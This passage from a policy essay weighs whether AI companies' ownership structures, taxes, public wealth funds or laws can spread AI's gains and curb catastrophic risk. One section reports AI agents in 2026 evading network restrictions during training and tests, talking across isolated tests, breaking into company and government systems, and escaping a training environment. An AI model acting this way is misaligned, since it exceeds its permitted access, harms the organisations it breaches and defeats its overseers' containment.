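Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 comes somewhat closer. The company refused to let the military use its models without restriction, because it objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost a contract worth up to $200 million. This was a real sacrifice, and ordinary shareholders might have objected. But the contract was worth at most a twenty-fifth of the $5 billion in the example, and the refusal may have helped the company's reputation with staff and customers. Anthropic's managers made the decision, so it is better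 evidence about them than about the trust. OpenAI, which also has a mission-driven structure, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The index's experts still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

The companies could make a better test possible without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's board could record what managers recommended for each major release, whether anyone asked for a delay, and how directors voted, then publish the record a year later. Anthropic could show whether the directors the trust chose voted differently from those the founders chose. Outsiders could then look at any disagreements to see which side won and what the company lost as a result, though if the two groups always voted the same way, the trust might simply have picked people who agreed with the founders.

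## Jobs and wealth: whether ownership or taxation should spread the gains

Special ownership can change who receives a company's profits, even if it never changes which models the company releases. That would matter a great deal if AI broke the usual link between economic growth and wages. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the danger is "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) connects that worry to the founders' promise to give away most of their stock. The economic data of late 2026 are much less dramatic than Amodei's warning, though some point in the same direction.

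### Jobs, pay and productivity in late 2026

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take this estimate from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report's researchers say the gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off, which would explain why unemployment has stayed low. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% smaller than usual, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

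A departure from an earlier trend is weak evidence of what caused it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but employers had hired unusually many office workers just before that.

Labour's share of US gross domestic income, measured as employees' pay and benefits, has also fallen, from about 58% in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. This may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, but most of the decline came before ChatGPT existed. Each percentage point is now worth roughly $320 billion a year.

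If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, about the average since 1947.

Two 2025 studies designed to isolate AI's effect had different results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. They compared workers within the same companies, so a company-wide hiring freeze could not explain the difference. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%.

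Both studies could be right, since an average over all workers can hide a loss among the youngest, and Danish employers may have adopted AI differently. Neither covers the agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

Forecasts differ even more. O'Neill and colleagues note that AI researchers mostly expect artificial general intelligence while economists mostly do not, and that many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as in past transitions. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, similarly estimates that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. If the main problem is moving workers into new jobs,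 cheaper training and looser licensing rules would help more than changing who owns OpenAI.

### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

The mechanisation of British industry shows how long workers can wait for their share of the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Over the next 60 years, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

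Some people never caught up, which the averages do not show. Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers around 1820 and fewer than 50,000 thirty years later, and the earnings of those who stayed in the trade collapsed.

Wages eventually rose without any special ownership of cotton mills. Allen argues that this happened because the mill owners reinvested their profits, and the new factories and railways needed workers. Unions and wider voting rights probably helped too. This is encouraging for AI only if new investment still creates jobs for people. A company that spends its profits on data centres and more AI agents may need few additional workers once construction is finished.

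### If income follows capital

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 50 and owners of capital 50. AI then triples income to 300, but machines do so much of the work that labour's share falls to 10%. Workers now receive 30, which is 40% less than before, and owners receive 270. In general, total wages fall when labour's share shrinks by a larger factor than the economy grows.

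In the US, the richest 10% of households own nearly 90% of household-owned shares, so most people's investments would not make up for lost wages. O'Neill and colleagues add that companies would struggle to sell what AI produces if ordinary people had no income. They suggest a wealth tax and a universal basic income.

However, compensation is easy to afford in this extreme case. A public fund that owned a tenth of the country's capital would receive 27, more than the 20 that workers lost. Compensation is harder to afford if AI replaces people without adding much to income. If income grew only to 120 and labour's share fell to 30%, workers would lose 14, but the same fund would receive only 8.4.

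Labour's share may not fall that far. If some essential step still needs a person, that person's work can become more valuable as machines make everything else cheap. People may also still prefer human nurses and teachers even when a machine could do the job.

The argument is also about capital in general, and AI companies own only a small part of it. The gains may go to landowners, chipmakers, businesses that use AI, or customers who pay lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI developers face strong competition, spreading ownership of their companies would spread only a small part of the gains from AI.

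### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The thresholds are shares of world output, which is now about $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company promises nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits in the next bracket. If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, about $11 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $160 billion on the rest, for a total of $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit.

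The proposal depends on companies signing before they have the money, because afterwards they have a strong reason to refuse. A company that will probably never earn so much gives up little by signing, and may gain goodwill with the public and its staff.

Anthropic would have to earn 16 times its current profit to reach the first threshold and owe anything under these terms. Mowshowitz reports that it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make about $7.4 billion of profit a year.

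No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's old profit caps worked similarly, and the company gave them up in 2025, when investors were growing more confident that it might one day exceed them. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to abandon. But a company could still move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed, and a competitor that refused to sign could offer its investors more.

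### Public wealth funds

Alaska and Norway invested oil revenue in public funds. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns part of the oil fields, and invests the proceeds abroad. Its fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year through the ordinary budget and pays no individual dividends.

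An American fund that paid out at the same rate as Norway's would need about $11 trillion to give every resident $1,000 a year. That is roughly eight times Anthropic's total value at its offering price. The $7 trillion fund that Sanders wants would pay each resident about $600 a year.

The two governments already controlled the oil, an advantage that is missing with AI. A state that wants shares in AI companies has to buy them, receive them as gifts or take them through a tax. Buying is the least disputed method, but it gives the public only the future growth in value, because the sellers keep the gains so far. A fund that bought a small stake in every large company would at least avoid depending on one AI developer, and would also own part of the businesses that profit from using AI.

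Politicians can still cut the payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved that year's dividend to about $1,000 because oil revenue had fallen. Despite the common worry that cash payments discourage work, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time. The dividend is far too small to live on, so the result may not hold for a full basic income.

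Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather spend the money on jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that a tight job market lets workers demand better pay and conditions. A cheque adds less to their bargaining power unless it is large enough for them to turn down a bad job.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside

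The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). This stake makes the Foundation the largest charity in the US by assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the stake's value. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received the shares only two months before the year ended.

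The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown. In eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. The 5% payout rule for American private foundations, if it applied, would require the foundation to pay out more than $8 billion a year. It could sell shares to fund this and, as Bracy pointed out, still control OpenAI.

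Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced in October 2026, holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the money could go to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", such as workers hurt by AI. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. If the board then added the full 2%, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice its value at the offering.

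Employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds up to three for each one. The founders have promised 80% of their own stock. At the offer price, and with OpenAI's stake at its end-of-2025 value, the sums look like this:

| | Value | Once per US resident | Once per person alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $205 | $8.50 |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | about $66 billion | $190 | $8 |
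| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | $330 | $13.50 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | $490 | $20 |

These sums are huge for charity but small compared with the wages they might have to replace. All four together would give each American about $1,200 once, roughly a week's pay for a typical full-time worker. Anthropic's fund alone could make up for a one-percentage-point fall in labour's share of US income for about 11 weeks.

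Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The three Anthropic rows add up to nearly 18%, so the claim is about right if everyone keeps their promises. But the founders' pledges make up almost half of the total, and Canelakes points out that the company's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

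The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic controls the fund's shares until the fund gives them or their proceeds to someone else. Anthropic has not published a timetable for giving them away, but has promised more details about who will govern the fund. Employees' gifts may also be slow to reach charities, because many will go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

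The value of all these gifts depends on the share price. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and fell to $87.64 two trading days later. Will Hobbs, an investment manager, thought even the offering valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The gifts are a partial hedge against AI's success, since they should be worth most if AI companies take a large share of the economy. They would be worth much less if competition destroyed the developers' profits while AI still displaced workers.

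### A small permanent tax

A tax on profits resembles a public shareholding without votes. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, so in a sense it has a claim on about a fifth of every profitable company's earnings. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion. If investors expected the company to pay the full 21%, they valued its profits before tax at about $1.8 trillion. Permanently raising the tax rate by four percentage points would then be worth $71 billion to the government, almost exactly as much as the company's Public Benefit Fund. This assumes that investors priced the shares correctly and that the tax increase would not change what the company does.

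The tax has the advantage of applying to every AI company, including those whose founders have promised nothing and those that do not exist yet. If the industry came to earn $1 trillion a year, four percentage points would raise $40 billion annually, or about $117 per American. At that rate, the tax would raise as much as Anthropic's fund is worth in less than two years.

At today's profits the tax would raise very little. An extra four percentage points on Anthropic's $7.4 billion profit is about $300 million, less than a dollar per American, and OpenAI would owe nothing while it loses money. By contrast, Anthropic's fund could in principle sell shares and spend billions now. A profits tax also raises little from a company that reinvests heavily and deducts the cost, even while its owners become very rich.

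Taxes on wealth can raise money from such owners. Each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and under American law a founder pays no tax on the gain until they sell. If they keep the shares until they die, their heirs can generally sell them without paying income tax on that gain. A 2% wealth tax would collect about $400 million a year from each founder, but private companies are difficult to value and rich people can move. Taxing gains at death would be a milder reform.

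A special tax on AI profits would also need a definition of AI. Google could attribute profits from its models to advertising, while a bank that replaced half its staff with AI might not count as an AI company. A higher tax on all corporate profits would avoid this problem. It would reach any company that gains from automation, though it would also tax companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Who chooses, and who gets left out

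Donors choose who benefits from donated shares. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health because their results are measurable. These may be excellent uses of the money, but an unemployed bookkeeper in Ohio has no claim on it and no vote on whether it should go to malaria nets or retraining.

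Taxpayers also bear part of the cost of these gifts, although donors choose the causes. An American who gives shares to charity can usually deduct their market value, within limits, and nobody pays capital gains tax on their increase in value. With a tax, elected officials choose how to spend the money, and they can also choose badly, for example by subsidising a favoured industry or cutting taxes for people who were never at risk of losing their jobs.

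Taxes are worse at spreading the gains across borders. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, workers in the Philippines lose their wages, while the bank makes its extra profit in the United States, where the Philippine government cannot tax it. O'Neill and colleagues warn of a similar imbalance within the AI industry, which relies on precarious data work in poorer countries while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. Countries can tax sales of AI services to their own residents, but that brings in little if the customers are abroad. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from its main parts. Even if fully enforced, the minimum tax would mostly benefit the countries where companies already report their profits.

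Donors can send money anywhere. If Anthropic's fund were divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $87, or about a month's income at that poverty line. That would do far more good than giving each American $205. But it would be a single payment, made only if Anthropic chose to make it, so no poor country could plan its budget around it.

Governments can wait to see whether AI replaces labour, but by then the owners of AI companies will have more money to spend on lobbying. A legislature could instead set the terms in advance, as the Windfall Clause does, by passing a tax now that takes effect only if labour's share of income stays below, say, 45% for two years. Companies that believe AI will create as many jobs as it destroys should not expect to pay it. A later legislature could still repeal the tax, but it would have to do so publicly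 while many voters were losing their wages.

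## Whether one company's structure can reduce the risk of catastrophe

Taxes and donated shares can spread the money AI makes, but they cannot stop a dangerous release. Mission-driven ownership might, because it lets directors hold back a model even when waiting costs the company more than it saves. In the earlier example, a delay cost the company $5 billion and spared society an expected $10 billion of damage, but the example did not account for the company's rivals.

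### When a rival releases anyway

Suppose a competitor will release a similar model whatever the company does. The public would then face most of the danger even if the company delayed. If the delay cuts the risk of the $2 trillion accident by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $2 billion to society but still costs the company $5 billion. Even directors who didn't care about profit might then release the model.

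Selfless directors would not count the full $5 billion as a loss to society, because some customers would buy from the competitor instead. If the competitor gained $2 billion, society would lose $3 billion, still more than the delay is worth. If the competitor gained more than $3 billion, delaying would be worthwhile even if it did not delay too, unless the directors feared what a less careful company would do with the money.

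If both companies waited, neither would take the other's customers. Each would lose $3 billion, and the risk would fall by the full half point.

| | Fall in risk | Expected damage avoided | Cost to society | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company waits | 0.1 points | $2 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion loss |
| Both wait | 0.5 points | $10 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion gain |

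Waiting can still be worthwhile if it changes what the competitor does. On these figures, the company should wait if there is more than a one in five chance that the competitor will wait too. It should also wait if the competitor will copy a safeguard from the extra safety work and this will cut the risk by more than a further 0.05 percentage points. The choice is easier for a company with a long lead. If it is six months ahead and the safety work takes three months, the competitor has nothing similar to release in the meantime, so the original figures apply.

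Relying on a lead is a problem because a company has to race to get one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says it also gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

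In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but suspects some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

Rivals seem to copy the easier measures. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic that its employees have, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Promises to pause have been less successful. Anthropic removed its promise in February, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

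### Stuart Russell's testimony

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. Russell told the court that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He said this "winner take all" race to develop AGI was itself a threat to humanity.

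Russell also described a tension between pursuing AGI and safety. But he did not review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its safety policies, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). His testimony was about the industry and did not show that OpenAI had been careless. It also didn't help Musk much, because xAI is in the same race to build AGI, and a pure nonprofit trying to build it first would be too.

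If Russell is right, the $5 billion in the example is far too low, since a company that waited might lose its place in the industry for good. Nobody knows whether the winner would take all. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, which suggests that leads are short. If so, losing first place matters less, but a rival will also soon release something similar, so a delay achieves less.

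eWeek mentions a RAND report from December 2025 that models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a situation, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. RAND found that the incentive to speed up remains until the competitors have some way to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks.

### The break-ins by AI agents

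Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on their network access during internal training and security tests. They communicated across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

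In June an OpenAI agent also breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

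A mission-driven structure does not prevent such incidents. The number of cases at each company is weak evidence of which is safest, because a company that runs more tests and searches its records more carefully will find more of them. The timing is more informative, because these agents caused harm during training and testing, before OpenAI's safety committee could use its best-known power, which is to stop a release.

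The committee's members also depend on what managers tell them. In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The damage was small, but the UN panel concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people could control more capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is guessing what future agents will be able to do, and his company competes with OpenAI. But he tells every frontier company, including his own, to act as though the incident had happened to it.

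OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. If the safety committee ordered that pause, disclosing that would give outsiders their best evidence yet that OpenAI's structure works.

### What governments did in 2026

An American executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing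 in practice.

The government has taken a model off the market against its developer's wishes, which no AI company's trustees or safety committee is known to have done. This weakens the argument that public rules always come too late. But a normal licensing system publishes its standards, whereas The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials who don't have to explain themselves could also use this power against a company they dislike. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models only months earlier.

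On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Under it, frontier companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee these steps. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

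The board committee resembles what Strine recommends for ordinary companies. If Google, Meta and xAI set up good committees, they will differ less from mission-driven companies. But the accord might delay a law. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A ruling against OpenAI would be a warning to every developer, whoever owns it. But the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so it would indirectly bear about a quarter of any penalty. By winning a penalty, California's attorney general would reduce the wealth of a charity whose assets he is supposed to protect.

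Two weeks later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach companies that no single country's law can. It is only a proposal so far, and Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

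### The companies' own proposals for limits

Amodei's September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed between companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He wrote that some agreements between competitors would raise legal problems and need government support.

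Anthropic has repeatedly said that slowing down alone would not be safer. In a June paper, it said it was willing to pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe", according to the extract in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. Mowshowitz takes the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

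A month later, Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is a real delay in this industry, and it comes before training, a stage that a safety committee reviewing only releases would not cover. The 14-day wait sets a precedent, but it leaves little time to understand a new model.

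On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier companies limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, to preserve humanity's control over its own future. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

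They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI's figures imply a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 2.1 for the models that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

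OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. Kaplan replied that Anthropic uses its own code, so nobody can compare the two companies' scores. He also warned that a limit on this measure, called perplexity, could push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, but their perplexity was almost the same, so a limit based on it would have treated them as equals.

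Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses a company's secret code the way they can repeat a car's crash test. Kaplan's suggestion to place outside evaluators in the companies would help, especially if they gave every company's models the same secret test.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* offers two explanations for such proposals. The companies may sincerely want rules that would also bind their competitors, or they may want to be able to say later that they warned everyone. The recent delays cost the companies money, which makes the second explanation less convincing. A limit on capabilities would also hurt the leading companies most, since others could catch up while the leaders waited.

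### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every AI company to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks its decisions and can do something about them, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They want each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested, and they want a company that has never stopped a system to say so.

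Their main proposal is a written record of every important decision, made before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. Objectors would stay anonymous, so that junior staff could object without harming their careers.

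Besides releases, the records would cover matters such as which tests a company ran and which incidents it treated as minor. In May 2026, someone at OpenAI should have had to record what the unauthorised traffic was and why it could wait. Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

The proposal's greatest strength is that a company could start publishing these records without slowing down or waiting for its competitors. But publishing a record doesn't require a company to delay a release. In the example, the record would show that the directors knew about the danger and released the model because a competitor was about to release its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record achieves little unless it has consequences, and they present it as a first step towards a contract and then a law.

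Lawsuits are another obstacle, because a public summary stating that an executive overruled a warning would greatly help California's lawyers. Companies would therefore have a reason to record fewer warnings. Fried and Reiter's objection to "self-appointed" guardians would also remain, because a company would still choose the people named.

The contract would give an independent supervisor the power to halt a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with banking, where supervisors do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised can inspect and report but cannot stop anything. A supervisor must also be willing to use its powers. Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

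The evidence for these proposals is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older ways of blocking an action, from referees to quarantine, and acknowledge that these are "principles, not proof". Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. They say that at most AI companies an outsider cannot stop anything, which understates outsiders' power, given what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Their proposal would still produce the evidence that outsiders most lack about OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust.

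### Whether company structure and law reinforce each other

If the directors of both companies in the example put the public first, each company would wait as long as it trusted the other to wait, because a joint delay leaves society $4 billion better off. The companies would need a way to check on each other, and probably the government's permission to cooperate. Directors who counted only their own company's money would reject an agreement to wait and would delay only if a law forced them to, since each company would lose $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of at most $1 billion.

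In theory, then, mission-driven boards should be more willing to accept binding limits. Anthropic is some evidence for this. In November Amodei called for a federal law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, whereas Anthropic's earlier draft of a federal bill would have overridden much state law. He also wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the new law. This standard is weaker than Weil's strict liability, but stronger than a law that would shield companies from liability if they complied.

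But leaders of ordinary companies have said similar things. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about the September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of its direction. Their companies all signed the accord too. Supporting a limit in general is easy, so a better test will be whether companies support a specific speed limit when Congress considers a bill. If OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for it while Google, Meta and xAI lobby against it, the form of ownership may matter. The founders' beliefs could still explain the split, unless the trustees or the Foundation had pushed reluctant managers to support the bill.

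A law would also make a mission-driven board more effective. Managers can tell cautious directors that a rival will release anyway, and the directors may have no good reply. If a law makes the rival wait too, managers can no longer make that argument, except about rivals the law can't reach. Directors who put the mission first can in turn help a regulator by reporting dangers that managers would rather hide, and they can withhold a model that meets every legal requirement but still seems unsafe.
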